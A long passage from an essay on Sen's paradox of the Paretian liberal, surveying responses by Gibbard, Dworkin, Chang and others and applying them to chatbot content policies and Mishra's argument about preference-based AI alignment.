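Gaertner and colleagues found the argument convincing and widened their account to let somebody else act on a person's behalf, in line with what that person would have chosen. This change seems sensible, but it weakens the appeal of game forms, which was that one could define a right without mentioning anybody's preferences. To judge whether the relatives have acted properly, one now has to know what the dead man wanted.

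The same paper has a case that points the other way. Suppose a man has a right that the state not persecute him for his religion, but he longs for martyrdom and would have the government execute him if he could. If the government executed him for his religion, it would still violate his right. The right forbids an action, whatever its holder prefers. So neither an account based on what people would choose nor one based on what they may do seems to cover every right.

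Sen's other reply is about how people decide which actions to permit. A game form can represent almost anything, including a feud between two mafia families in which the available actions are murder, abduction and arson. For it to represent a system of rights, somebody must decide which actions are permissible. Gaertner and colleagues call this an important question but set it aside. In *Minimal Liberty* (1992), Sen argued that outcomes and preferences still matter here, because people decide what to permit partly by considering what it will lead to.

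Suppose the library allows L to read the disputed book and has to decide whether she may read it aloud. In an empty room there is no reason to stop her. If P is sitting at the next desk, he will hear, against his wishes, a book he has chosen not to read, and that outcome is why one might forbid it. The library could forbid reading aloud altogether, forbid it when somebody objects, or set aside a room for it. All three rules are game forms, and choosing sensibly between them requires some view about what P and L are entitled to have happen, which is what Sen's condition is meant to express.

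This reply is persuasive about how a society should choose its rights. It is a weaker defence of the idea that P is decisive over his walls when his preference depends on L's walls, because the reasons for letting P paint his walls aren't reasons to guarantee that they match L's. Outcomes can help to justify permissions even if not every permission guarantees an outcome.

Motives pose a further difficulty for game forms. Pattanaik and Xu consider an employee's right to practise the religion of her choice. Her employer may dismiss her for poor work but not for being a Muslim. Whether dismissing her violates her right depends on the employer's reason, so a list of permitted actions will misstate the right whether it includes "dismiss her" or leaves it out. They think the problem affects practically every right to do something, because such rights usually forbid others to punish a person for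 using them.

### When people disagree about whose business it is

All of these accounts assume that people agree on what belongs to whom. P and L may disagree about colours, but they agree on whose bedroom is whose. Chung (2018) drops this assumption in *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World*. He adds people's perspectives to the usual framework alongside their preferences, so that two people can see the same alternative differently. People might all agree that everyone should decide their own private matters and still disagree irreconcilably about which matters those are. His formal results imply that a collective choice consistent with everyone's rights can quickly become impossible as perspectives grow more diverse.

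L wants the front of her house painted pink, and P, who lives opposite, wants it white. L sees the two alternatives as differing only in the colour of her property. P sees them as differing in the view from his bedroom window, which he regards as part of his home. If each is decisive over whatever he or she sees as private, both are decisive over the same pair, and the collective has to rank each colour above the other. Giving two people the same pair looked like an obvious mistake in the proof of Sen's theorem, but here it happens without carelessness, because L and P each apply a principle they both accept to the world as he or she sees it.

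Describing rights as actions doesn't settle this dispute. A game form can let L paint the front of her house, or let her paint it only with P's consent, and either version avoids contradiction. But P and L would have to agree on which version to adopt, and each could reasonably say that the other's version gives the other person a decision that isn't theirs to make.

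## Should preferences about other people's private choices count?

In the book example, P and L agree about only one pair of alternatives: both would rather P read the book than L. But P doesn't want to read it and L does, so if each cared only about their own reading, both would prefer that L read it. The unanimous preference that completes Sen's cycle therefore comes from their nosy preferences about each other's reading, and several of Sen's critics have thought that a collective decision should ignore such preferences. One could assume that people don't have them, let people withdraw them, or refuse to count them.

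### Caring more about other people's affairs than one's own

In *Liberal Values and Independence* (1975), the social choice theorist Julian Blau looked at nosy preferences that are stronger than the same person's preference about their own affairs. We usually can't tell from a ranking how strong someone's preferences are, but we can sometimes tell which of two is stronger. P most prefers that nobody reads the book (z), then that only he reads it (x), then that only L reads it (y). Since x lies between z and y, the gap between z and y must be larger than the gap between z and x on any scale that fits his ranking. The first gap is how much P minds L reading the book, and the second is how much he minds reading it himself, so he minds L reading it more.

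L ranks x first, y second and z third. Her preference for x over z, which concerns P's reading, is likewise stronger than her preference for y over z, which concerns her own. Both are meddlesome in Blau's sense, because each opposes what the other wants in the other's own affairs and feels more strongly about that than about their own affairs.

In a society of two people with one protected pair each, Sen's conflict arises only if both are meddlesome, as they are in both of the profiles that produced a cycle in the count of 36. When the protected pairs have no alternative in common, P must rank the alternatives d, a, b, c and L must rank them b, c, d, a to produce a cycle. Each person then disagrees with the other about the other's pair, and ranks their own pair between those two alternatives. The conflict therefore can't arise if either person cares more about their own affairs.

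This stops being true with three people. Suppose a third person, T, also has a protected pair, and there are six alternatives:

| Person | Preference about own pair | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| P | a over b | f, a, d, e, b, c |
| L | c over d | b, c, f, a, d, e |
| T | e over f | d, e, b, c, f, a |

All three prefer b to c, d to e, and f to a. Together with the protected choices, this makes the collective ranking cycle from a through f and back to a. P opposes L by ranking d above c, and he opposes T by ranking f above e. But each of these preferences overlaps with his preference for a over b without spanning it, so his ranking doesn't show that he cares more about other people's affairs than his own. The same is true of L and T, so the conflict can arise in a group with no meddlesome members.

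Stricter assumptions work for larger groups. *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox* reports that no cycles occur, with or without the Pareto condition, if each person's preferences about her own private attributes are independent of all other attributes. This independence has to exclude the trade-off that P and L both make, in which they give up what they want for themselves to change what the other reads. It isn't enough that P prefers not to read the book, whatever L does, because P had that preference when the library bought a second copy, and the conflict still arose.

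Craven (1982), in *Liberalism and Individual Preferences*, proposed treating liberalism as a feature of people's preferences rather than of the aggregation rule. A liberal P would adopt L's preference about L's reading as his own. He would then rank y first, z second and x last, so he and L would no longer both prefer x to y. Craven calculated that such deference also makes majority cycles rarer. With three people, three alternatives and no ties, the chance that no alternative wins by majority is 1 in 18 if all rankings are equally likely. It falls to 1 in 27 in his example, where two of the three people each defer to someone else over one pair.

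In Craven's view, L's freedom lasts only as long as enough people support it. He thinks this is how rights work in practice, and he may be right, but a right that depends on other people's approval is of little use to someone whose reading they disapprove of. His liberal P is also unusually accommodating, since most people who tolerate a book they dislike do not come to prefer that others read it.

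### Withdrawing a preference

P can wish that L wouldn't read the book and still think his wish shouldn't influence whether she does. Sen used this distinction in *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976) to weaken the Pareto condition. Under his *conditional Pareto principle*, the collective must prefer one alternative to another if everyone prefers it and wants that preference to count.

Sen then showed that one person who respects the rights of others can be enough to restore consistency. Such a person asks for only some of their own preferences to count, namely those that fit into a single consistent ranking together with everyone's preferences about their own protected pairs. The protected preferences must also not form a cycle by themselves, as they did with the two bedrooms. If both conditions hold, a rule can satisfy minimal liberalism and the conditional Pareto principle whatever preferences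 people have.

To see why, suppose there were a cycle. Each step would follow either somebody's protected preference or a preference that everyone wanted to count. The person who respects others' rights has a consistent ranking that contains both kinds of step, so it would contain the whole cycle. This is impossible, because a consistent ranking cannot contain a cycle.

In the book example, L's protected preference puts y above z and P's puts z above x, so the only ranking that contains both is y, z, x. If P respects L's rights, he can ask for his preference for z over x to count, but he has to withdraw his preferences for z over y and x over y. Withdrawing only his preference for z over y would not remove the cycle, because the cycle doesn't depend on P's opinion about whether L should read the book or leave it unread. He must also withdraw his preference for reading the book himself over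 letting L read it, although that preference is partly about his own reading.

L could break the cycle in the same way. So could a third person, as Craven points out, even one with no protected choice of their own. If everyone in a town would rather P had the book than L, but one resident declines to have that preference counted, the library no longer has to act on it. In a large town, somebody may prefer that L have the book, which breaks the unanimity without anyone withholding a preference. Sen's result matters most in small groups, where there may be nobody else to object.

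If L withdraws her preference and reads the book herself, she and P may both still like this less than P reading it. The law professor Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, doubts that this violates the Pareto condition in any troubling way. If L refuses to send P the book because she thinks his reading is his own business, then all things considered she prefers not to send it. Sen distinguishes what people desire from what they would choose, so he can reply that L would still be happier if P read it. But Chang observes that the same conflict could arise in a society of one. Someone who would enjoy a book might refrain from reading it on principle, and few people would call this a paradox of collective choice.

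Chang seems right that nobody has a complaint if L holds back for reasons of her own. But Sen's result depends on somebody holding back, because if everyone in the group insists on having every preference counted, the conditional Pareto principle is the same as the original condition and the cycle returns.

### Refusing to count nosy preferences

The collective could also disregard nosy preferences without anyone's permission. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended this approach in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), which Chang discusses at length. Dworkin distinguished *personal preferences*, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from *external preferences*, about what other people get. If a law school excludes black students, a white applicant has a personal preference for the exclusion if he favours it because it improves his own chances, and an external preference if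 he favours it out of contempt for black people. Dworkin thought that anyone who judges policies by adding up satisfied preferences should count only the personal ones.

In the book example, P's personal preference is not to read, so under this policy he ranks y and z equally, with x below them. L's is to read, so she ranks y first, with x and z equal below it. Both now prefer y to x, which reverses the unanimous preference that caused the paradox. The collective ranking can then be y, z, x, and L reads the book.

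Dworkin's first argument was that counting external preferences means counting some people twice. If L's neighbours all dislike her way of life, her chance of getting what she wants depends on their opinion of her as well as on what they want for themselves. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out somebody's preference looks more like undercounting that person. Chang agrees that calling it double counting assumes the conclusion, since it is double counting only if external preferences shouldn't count.

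Dworkin later considered a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. The reason for adding up preferences is that everyone's should have equal weight. The Nazi rejects this, so Dworkin held that a method based on equal weight cannot treat his preference as neutral data. Chang doesn't think counting it would be a logical contradiction, because one can believe a view is false and still count the satisfaction of those who hold it. But counting the preference would mean making some people worse off to gratify supporters of a political theory one rejects, simply because it is popular.

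Giving external preferences less weight would not solve the problem because, however small the weight, a large enough number of hostile onlookers would still outweigh the people they dislike. Chang therefore excludes these preferences entirely when people's interests conflict.

The economist John Harsanyi at first proposed a narrower exclusion that left out sadism, envy, resentment and malice but kept people's concern for family and friends. He argued that our obligations to others come from general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another out of spite.

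Whether this resolves the book example depends on motives. L wants P to read the book partly because she would enjoy his discomfort. If the collective discards that preference, L and P no longer both prefer x to y, and there is no cycle. But if L thinks the book would do P good, and P wants to protect L from something he believes will harm her, Harsanyi's narrower exclusion leaves their preferences in place and the cycle remains. Their rankings are the same in both versions, so a rule that uses only rankings could not apply Harsanyi's test. It could apply Dworkin's test to y and z, because these differ only in what L reads.

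Dworkin thought that a democracy cannot separate the personal and external parts of voters' preferences. He therefore treated certain rights, such as free expression and free choice in sexual relations, as a substitute for filtering out the external part. These rights take certain decisions away from the majority because external preferences are especially likely to determine the outcome. An annotator's choice between two chatbot answers combines personal and external preferences in much the same way as a vote does.

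### Altruism and moral concern

In the example of the useful but dull guide to dental hygiene, P and L's concern for each other's teeth is not malicious or intolerant, so no one needs protection from it. Dworkin would still discard it because it is an external preference. The collective would then prefer that neither read the guide, though both would be happier if both did.

The exclusion can also cover preferences about a person's own life. Dworkin would not count an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more, because it depends on a view about what others should have. Chang thinks this excludes too much. If environmentalists enjoy recycling because they believe in it, a planner who ignored that benefit would have a reason to make them recycle less. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, law professors who oppose excluding any preferences, give the example of an opera singer who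 enjoys pleasing the audience and performs partly for that reason. If that enjoyment didn't count, the singer might have to stay at home.

Chang counts moral views when they shape what people want for themselves and excludes them when people want to impose them on others. If P refuses the book because he thinks it immoral, that preference counts fully, but his view that L shouldn't read it doesn't count against her. The recycler's and the singer's preferences also count, because each is deciding about their own activities, but P and L's concern for each other's teeth is still external.

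Harsanyi's narrower exclusion would keep that concern too, but it would also keep some less attractive preferences. A man may bear no ill will towards people of another race and still take more pleasure in the success of his own. Counting his sympathy in policy would favour the groups with the most sympathisers. Harsanyi later accepted Dworkin's view that all external preferences should be excluded, even altruistic ones. This would prevent such favouritism, but it would also disregard ordinary kindness.

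### When someone else's choice is a real cost

Some critics deny that nosy preferences differ in kind from other preferences. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971) that the paradoxes of social choice could be solved if one could measure how strong people's preferences are and compare them between people. Since this is difficult, he regarded liberalism as a partial solution. This is appealing for sleeping positions, since the sleeper usually cares more than anyone else, and letting her decide gives roughly the right result without measuring anyone's preferences.

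In the book example, comparing the intensities of preferences removes the cycle but protects little of each person's liberty. Suppose P values z at 10, x at 8 and y at 0, while L values x at 10, y at 8 and z at 0. The totals are 18 for x, 10 for z and 8 for y, so P has to read the book. Other numbers that fit the two rankings could put z first, but none could put y first, because both people prefer x to y. Adding up intensities therefore never selects y, which is the result when P and L each decide about their own reading. If liberalism is only a substitute for measuring intensities, better measurement would weaken the case for it.

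Saari and Petron also take the objections seriously. In every one of Sen's cycles, each person suffers a strong negative externality, meaning that somebody else's choice affects them badly, so Saari and Petron conclude that the cycles describe a dysfunctional society. They suggest paying more attention to the rights of the victims. Their model is the noise law, which limits how loudly people may play music in public but which the authorities enforce only if somebody complains. In their other example, smokers once smoked freely in restaurants because non-smokers had too little power to retaliate, and open conflict began when that changed.

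These comparisons are less convincing for the book. The non-smoker breathes the smoke, whereas P suffers from L's reading only because he disapproves of it. Saari and Petron suggest that John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of a protected sphere, would not have protected actions that create victims. But according to *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019), Mill judged actions by their effect on other people's objective interests and did not think that a mere preference created such an interest. On this view, P has an interest in clean air but not in whether L reads the novel. Someone who thinks preferences do create interests could accept the rest of Mill's principle and side with P.

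Saari and Petron's measure of an objection's strength also depends on which alternatives are listed, since an objection is strong only if the objector ranks something between the two at issue. Suppose the only alternatives are that L reads the novel or that she doesn't, and P would rather she didn't. His objection is not strong, because there is no third alternative to rank between them. If the library then acquires an abridged edition, and P thinks L's reading it would be worse than her reading neither but better than her reading the full novel, his objection becomes strong, though neither the novel nor his opinion of it has changed. Under Saari and Petron's repair, L would now lose her right to choose the novel.

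Only one person has to give way to break a cycle, and Saari and Petron suggest that this person could be chosen by counting how many people each choice affects. If most of the town shared P's disapproval, L would have to give way. This would bring back what Sen disliked about majority rule.

### Why follow a unanimous preference?

Whichever of these filters is used, ignoring nosy preferences can lead to an outcome that everyone involved likes less than an available alternative. If L reads the book because the collective ignored part of what she and P wanted, both may truthfully say that they would have preferred the other outcome. Kaplow and Shavell generalized this point in *The Conflict Between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle* (1999) and related papers. They argued that any standard for judging policies that gives weight to something other than how well off people judge themselves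 to be will sometimes recommend a policy that makes everyone worse off.

Roughly, the argument starts with two outcomes that everyone likes equally but that the standard ranks differently, perhaps because one of them satisfies somebody's nosy preference. If everyone gets an extra penny in the lower-ranked outcome, everyone prefers it, but the standard still ranks it lower unless a penny makes its evaluation jump. Kaplow and Shavell concluded that anyone who accepts the Pareto condition should give such standards no weight.

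Chang replies that a theory of fairness can accept the jump. It can put the Pareto condition first and turn to its other principles only when people disagree, since those principles are meant to decide whose interests may give way to whose. Kaplow and Shavell found this odd, because a tiny change in the facts can then change the basis of the decision. Fairness is irrelevant if a reform benefits everyone, even if one person gains only a penny, but it matters if that person loses a penny instead. Chang answers that the person then loses for the sake of others, and even a small loss raises the question of whether it's fair to impose it.

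This answer works well for the penny but doesn't by itself solve the problem of the book. Suppose the collective counts external preferences when everyone agrees and ignores them otherwise. P and L both prefer x to y, so x goes above y. They disagree about the other two pairs, and their personal preferences put y above z and z above x, which recreates Sen's cycle. Chang avoids the cycle only because he also lets people waive their rights, so whether L's claim to the book holds depends on what else she could get by giving it up.

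The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that the search for a filter started from a mistake about liberalism. In his 1986 essay *Lady Chatterley's Lover and Doctor Fischer's Bomb Party*, he wrote that he simply denied the principle that Sen attributed to liberals. For Barry, a protected sphere keeps out unwanted interference. It lets L decide what she reads, but it doesn't imply that the world is better when she reads the book than when P does. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023), a historical review of the debates of the 1970s and 1990s, finds that other critics repeatedly reached a similar conclusion, that Sen's liberalism was itself rather "illiberal".

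If Barry is right, nobody has to exclude P's preferences before letting L read the book. P may still wish that she wouldn't, and an observer may even agree that both would be happier if he had the book, but neither gives anyone the authority to take it from her. L and P remain free to agree to a swap.

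## Can people escape the conflict by waiving or trading their rights?

If P and L are free to agree to a swap, P can promise to read the book and L can promise to leave it alone. The result is x, which both prefer to y. The third proposal in Gibbard's 1974 paper is similar but doesn't require an agreement. It lets a right lapse when using it would do its holder no good.

### Edwin, Angelina and the judge

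Gibbard took his example from Gilbert and Sullivan's comic operetta *Trial by Jury*. Angelina sues Edwin for breaking his promise to marry her, and the judge ends the case by marrying her himself. *A new approach to rights in social choice theory which incorporates utilitarianism* (Barrett, Petron-Brunel and Salles, 2004) sets out the preferences Gibbard gave the couple. Angelina would most like to marry Edwin, but would rather marry the judge than stay single. Edwin would most like them both to stay single. Failing that, he would rather marry Angelina than think of her happily married to the judge.

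Nobody may force Edwin to marry, so the collective must rank both staying single above his marrying Angelina. Angelina may marry the judge, who is willing, so that goes above both staying single. But she and Edwin both prefer their own wedding to hers with the judge, which completes a cycle. (The judge wants whatever Angelina wants, so he doesn't upset the unanimity.)

Gibbard pointed out that if Edwin insisted on his right to stay single and refused Angelina, she would marry the judge, which is the outcome Edwin likes least. A sensible Edwin wouldn't insist, so his right lapses. Angelina keeps her right to marry the judge, because staying single is already her worst outcome and using the right can't leave her with anything worse. Without Edwin's right there is no cycle, and he marries Angelina.

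Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, restates the rule precisely. Suppose someone has a right to outcome a over outcome b. The right lapses if a chain of steps leads from a to an outcome that the holder likes no better than b. Each step must follow either a unanimous preference or another person's preference about something that person has a right to decide. Every outcome in the chain must be available, and a chain that leads only to b doesn't count.

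Here is the same test for the book:

| Right | What can follow if its holder uses it | Does it lapse? |
|---|---|---|
| P may leave the book unread (z over x) | L reads it (y), which P likes less than reading it himself (x) | Yes |
| L may read the book (y over z) | Both prefer x to y, and x is L's favourite | No |

Without P's right, x ranks above y and y above z, so P reads the book. If the library has two copies, L also loses her right to read once P is reading.

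Gibbard proved that a rule of this kind can always select at least one outcome, whatever preferences people have. It can do so while satisfying the Pareto condition and giving each person a right, in this weaker sense, over every pair of outcomes that differ only in one feature of the world, such as the colour of that person's own walls. He concluded, in words that Chang quotes, that a libertarian can accept the Pareto condition and still claim that "in a strong sense, everyone has rights". P is guaranteed the right to refuse the book unless refusing would lead to an outcome he likes less.

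### What the lapsing rule costs

In the book example, Gibbard's rule yields the same choices as the loophole in Sen's conditions, which left P free to refuse the book only when L couldn't have it. But Gibbard gives a reason for this limit, which is that P would rather not refuse the book if L would then get it.

Karni thinks Gibbard's solution still has a serious drawback. If the judge were already married, Edwin could stay single. Because the judge is free, Edwin has to marry, although the judge marries nobody in either case. Karni proved that if a rule has Gibbard's guarantee and doesn't depend on people's opinions of unavailable outcomes, it will sometimes select a different outcome when one it wouldn't have selected is removed. What is just then depends on which other outcomes are possible. This seems tolerable in Edwin's case, because whether the judge is free affects what Edwin can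 expect if he refuses to marry.

Lying is a more serious problem. Suppose that Angelina would really rather stay single than marry the judge. Edwin's right then holds, and both stay single. But if she says that she would marry the judge, Edwin's right lapses and she gets the husband she wanted. Edwin can bluff back by claiming that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself. His right then holds again, but unless Angelina backs down, she marries the judge, which is the worst outcome for both her and Edwin. Karni points out that the result depends on the parties' personalities, what they know and how they negotiate, and that calling that result a just one means accepting choices reached through threats and cheating.

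L could use the same trick. If she doesn't want to read the book but would enjoy P having to read it, she only has to say that she will read it unless he does.

Chang reports that Sen had a different objection. When personal rights and the Pareto condition conflict, Gibbard's system always cuts back the rights and never the Pareto condition, which Sen found hard to justify. Chang answers that the person who loses the right is also the one who cares more about something else, as P does about L's reading. That is a good answer if P has reported his ranking truthfully and wants the collective to act on it, but the rule applies whether or not he wants that.

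### Making a deal

An actual contract would get P's consent. The economist Peter Bernholz argued in *Is a Paretian Liberal Really Impossible?* (1974) that Sen's proof shows only that some situations call for a decision rule other than liberalism, and free exchange is an obvious candidate. The political theorist Russell Hardin, whom Chang also quotes, thought Sen "transparently wrong" to call x an illiberal outcome, because the rights to exchange and to contract are among the most important that liberals defend.

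Harel and Nitzan, in *The Libertarian resolution of the Paretian liberal paradox* (1987), considered letting people trade the rights themselves. In the book example, P could let L decide whether he reads it, and L could let P decide whether she does. L would choose x over z and P would choose z over y, giving the ranking x, z, y. This agrees with their unanimous preference for x over y, so there is no cycle.

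Both people want such a swap because both are meddlesome in Blau's sense. In the three-person cycle, where nobody was meddlesome, the rankings don't show that anyone would want to swap. Gekker (1991), in *On the impossibility of an envy-free Paretian liberal*, compared Harel and Nitzan's idea of a "non-exchangeable" system of rights with the theory of fair division, and found that some definitions of a fair assignment of rights lead to new impossibilities while others can be satisfied.

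The deal may have a different outcome if money is involved. In Schwartz's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice*, L owns the only copy left on the market and sells it to P for a considerable price before she has read it. P then locks it away, so nobody reads it. Both gain, since P gets his favourite outcome and L gets enough money to make up for not reading the book. Schwartz argues that property and markets evolve to stop such conflicts from spreading, and he complains that social choice theorists ignore these institutions. His solution works, but it adds an alternative that Sen's example left out, in which nobody reads the book and L is richer. It also requires L to own the last copy, because P would have paid for nothing if she could buy another one the next day.

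*The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* reviews a debate about Sen's result published in the journal *Analyse & Kritik* in 1996. The economist James Buchanan, one of the contributors, treated rights as powers to act, as Nozick did. As *Buchanan as classical liberal* puts it, only a dictator could have full control over outcomes. People who believe in free contract see an outcome that nobody wants as a reason to start bargaining.

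In *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996), the economist Dennis Mueller places the contract much earlier. Rights come from a constitution that all members of the community agree to before particular disputes arise. Mueller shows that these rights can produce a similar paradox, but argues that if the constitution protects the right actions, the paradox will be rare and do little harm when it occurs. P and L may then be stuck with y, but under a rule that usually serves them both well. This is a sensible defence of protecting people's reading, though it accepts occasional violations of the Pareto condition.

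All these bargains depend on what Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, calls the principle of free contract. Under this principle, the government shouldn't stop adults from voluntarily making an exchange that has no bad effects on others. Basu considers the principle ill-defined, partly because it presumes that we know what "voluntary" means. It is hard to say whether Edwin's proposal to Angelina is voluntary, because he makes it only because she will otherwise marry the judge. Barrett and colleagues treat the marriage as a free choice that violates nobody's rights. That seems right if Angelina really would marry the judge, since she threatens only to do what she is entitled to do, but it is less clear if she is bluffing. They add that society might forbid the wedding because Edwin's motive is unethical, in which case Angelina marries the judge. They trace this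 objection to Blau.

### Keeping to the deal

Sen doubted that P would keep his side of the bargain. P's favourite outcome is that nobody reads the book, and once L has handed over the only copy, P can bring that about by not reading it. If there are two copies, L can cheat too, by reading the other copy after P has started his, and they face the prisoner's dilemma again.

Gekker (1990), in *On the meta-strategic inconsistency of a Paretian liberal*, showed that people can't resolve the paradox by basing their use of rights on predictions of each other's choices, if both must predict each other completely. To do without enforcement, P would read only if he foresaw that L would abstain, and L would abstain only if she foresaw that P would read.

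So somebody may have to enforce the contract. The philosopher John Holbo thought the deal perfectly consistent with liberalism, but a reader who signed himself dsquared objected in the comments on Holbo's *Lewd and Prude* (2009). He wrote that if L picked up a copy a week later and read it, the state would have to make her pay a penalty, and imprison her if she refused. He thought a liberal state shouldn't enforce contracts of this kind. Holbo replied that believers in free contract have always accepted that the state will enforce some stupid agreements, and that it can still refuse extreme ones, such as selling oneself into slavery. Another reader pointed out that two friends could make the agreement without involving the state. Only their friendship would then stop them from cheating. P's side of the bargain is also unusually hard to check, because he could turn the pages without reading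 them.

Chang regards all this as a practical matter. The swap may be impossible to arrange, but that doesn't show it would be bad, and Sen conceded this. Chang is right if the question is whether x is better than y. But "P reads the book while an inspector watches him" is a different outcome from x, and P and L might both prefer y to it. If they would keep the bargain only under supervision, their preference for x over y doesn't show that they would want the bargain.

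### Why not offer the deal?

In *Minimal Liberty*, Sen saw no reason why people shouldn't generally be able to trade rights of this kind, but he thought the important question was whether P and L would seek a contract to do so at all. If people attach some importance to minding their own business, he wrote, "that odd contract need not in fact materialize". L might decide that the liberal thing to do is to read what she likes and let P do the same.

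Chang asks what L's scruple would be about. If she worries about P's right not to read, P can answer that the right is his and he wants to waive it. Overruling him to protect his liberty would be a strange way to respect it. L's reason would then have to concern her own freedom to read, which she values less than getting P to read. Chang doesn't think liberalism gives L a reason to refuse. Sen could reply that people have their own reasons for leaving others alone, whether or not liberalism requires it. Sen (1996) suggests in *Rights*, his contribution to the *Analyse & Kritik* debate, that the paradox also bears on what we mean by "preference" and "unanimity".

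Defenders of contract argue that a right is a weaker liberty if its holder may not trade it. If P may not only read the book or refuse it, but also promise to read it in return for something he values more, he has a third option. Taking that option away for his own protection treats him as unable to judge his own interests. Gibbard thought a libertarian might find this "too paternalistic".

The economist D. K. Osborne argued in 1975 that liberty and the Pareto condition could never conflict, because liberty matters only when people disagree and the Pareto condition applies only when they agree. Sen called this a plain error of logic. Even if the two never apply to the same pair of alternatives, they can still conflict by ranking different pairs, as the book example shows. Chang thinks Osborne's point survives if liberalism leaves a pair unranked whenever the person with the right wants to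 waive it. That version of liberalism is consistent, but it is weaker than Sen's condition.

The case for letting people trade is strong when they know each other, understand the terms and can rely on each other's word. It gives much less support to an authority that acts as though they had traded because it thinks they would have, given their preferences. P might accept a trade he made himself but resent an authority acting as though he had made it, even if he ended up with the same book.

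### Bargaining among the users of a chatbot

Both remedies look much harder to use with AI services, though this is only an inference from the book example, since none of these writers had such services in mind. P and L would have to find each other. A service with a million users has nearly 500 billion possible pairs, and L has no way of knowing which strangers mind her reading explicit stories, or what they would agree to in return for her giving them up. If ten thousand people mind, each would benefit from her abstaining no matter who made the deal, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to make it. P also could not buy the last copy of the story, because the chatbot can always write another.

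Checking that L had kept her promise would mean inspecting her private conversations, perhaps with several companies' chatbots, since she could break it on any of them. Knowing that the chatbot had sent P the story wouldn't show that he had read it, because he could close the window. Two friends who trusted each other could still make the swap without these checks. A company could skip the bargaining and apply Gibbard's rule itself, but it would need to know how each user ranks outcomes that include what other people receive. Users would have the same reason to exaggerate those rankings as Angelina had.

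## When is an AI's answer one person's own business?

P and L could consider bargaining over explicit stories only because the chatbot can write one for L without writing one for P. Suppose instead that the developer has to treat everyone alike, so that either both receive explicit stories or neither does. Of the four outcomes in the library with two copies, only "both" and "nobody" remain. P wants "nobody" and L wants "both", so they share no preference that could conflict with anybody's liberty, and there is no cycle.

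If an AI treats everyone alike, any change in what L receives also changes what P receives, so neither L nor P has much of a claim to settle the matter alone. Minimal liberalism would have to make both of them decisive over the same pair of options, which is contradictory even without the Pareto condition. Treating everyone alike avoids Sen's conflict only because it leaves nobody a private choice to protect.

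With more shared outcomes, one could make P and L decisive over different pairs, but it's hard to see why anyone would. Suppose a search engine shows everybody the same AI-written paragraph about a politician, and its editors must choose among four drafts. No rule can let P settle the choice between two of the drafts and L the choice between the other two, and still follow unanimous preferences on every profile. But the paragraph is no more P's business than anyone else's, so nothing is lost if he can't settle it. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), a mathematical paper on comparing preferences, similarly argues that Sen's condition is sensible for the colour of a person's wallpaper but would give at least two individuals dictatorial power over some aspect of state surveillance.

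Now suppose each account on the chatbot has a switch that allows explicit scenes in that user's stories. Sen's alternatives become x, where only P's switch is on; y, where only L's is on; and z, where both are off. If P and L rank these as they ranked the outcomes for the book, both prefer x to y. An authority that followed this shared preference would turn the switch on for P, who wants it off, and off for L, who wants it on. Since y and z differ only in what L reads on her own screen, the case for letting her choose between them is as strong as it was for the book.

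A uniform policy can leave private choices private, even without switches. Suppose the developer can have the model either write explicit fiction for any adult who asks or refuse everyone, and that L asks for a story and P never does. Under the permissive policy only L receives a story, and under the strict one nobody does. Sen's alternatives are outcomes, and these two outcomes differ only in what L receives, even though both policies apply to all users and so may seem to be everyone's business. Whether L's answer is a private matter depends on whether it can change while everyone else's stays the same, not on whether one model serves both people.

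### Must a model fail every user?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback. He treats the people who compare a model's answers as voters and the possible answers as alternatives. His statement of the theorem is correct, and uses the version for rules that choose without ranking. The trouble is with his example, which has three possible outputs about a political party:

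1. Party X is fascist.
2. Party X is not fascist.
3. Party X has a complicated agenda that fits neither description.

A strongly opposes the party but would rather the model stayed neutral than reveal his bias, so he ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2. B doesn't mind revealing his politics and ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual rights means ranking 3 above 1, because nobody should force A to reveal his views. It also means ranking 2 above 3, because B should be free to assert what he believes. Mishra concludes that these rights are inconsistent with the Pareto condition.

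A's and B's outputs together give the ranking 2, 3, 1, which satisfies the Pareto condition. A and B agree only on 1 and 3, where both prefer 3, and the ranking puts 3 above 1. One person's ranking can never break the condition either, since that person prefers whatever everyone prefers, so Mishra is wrong to add that taking the outputs from only one of the two people would break it.

A cycle would require both people to prefer 1 to 2. A already does. For B to do so while still preferring 2 to 3, he would have to rank the options 1, 2, 3. His first choice would then be for the model to call the party fascist, although in Mishra's story he feels strongly that the party isn't.

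In Sen's example, L puts x first because she would enjoy P having to read the book. Mishra's outputs don't specify who receives them, so B has no comparable reason. This is also why it is hard to regard the choice between outputs 1 and 3 as A's private affair. A may want to keep his politics to himself, but a model's statement about a party isn't a statement by A. One can repair the example by making the disputed item an essay that attacks the party and specifying who gets it in each alternative. P, who supports the party, would prefer that nobody read the essay, but would prefer to read it himself than have it persuade L. L would enjoy reading it, and would enjoy P's reading it even more.

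Sen's theorem doesn't imply Mishra's conclusion that any AI built with this method will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension", because the actual users may not have preferences that produce the conflict. If they all want the same answers, one model can suit them all. Even when they disagree, a model that always follows L suits L in every respect. Mishra himself observes that a rule can meet the other conditions and still respect one person's rights.

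He also takes the theorem to mean that a democratic method can't let more than one person build their private preferences into a model, whatever the others want. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe a family of rules that includes counterexamples. They study AI decisions that affect more than one person, such as who receives a donated kidney, and let people vote separately on each request the system will face. A vote for a response can never count against it, and a response that everyone votes for wins. Within those limits, a rule can weight the votes in any way, and differently for each request. So one rule in the family gives L the only vote on her own requests and P the only vote on his, and a rule could do the same for each of a million users.

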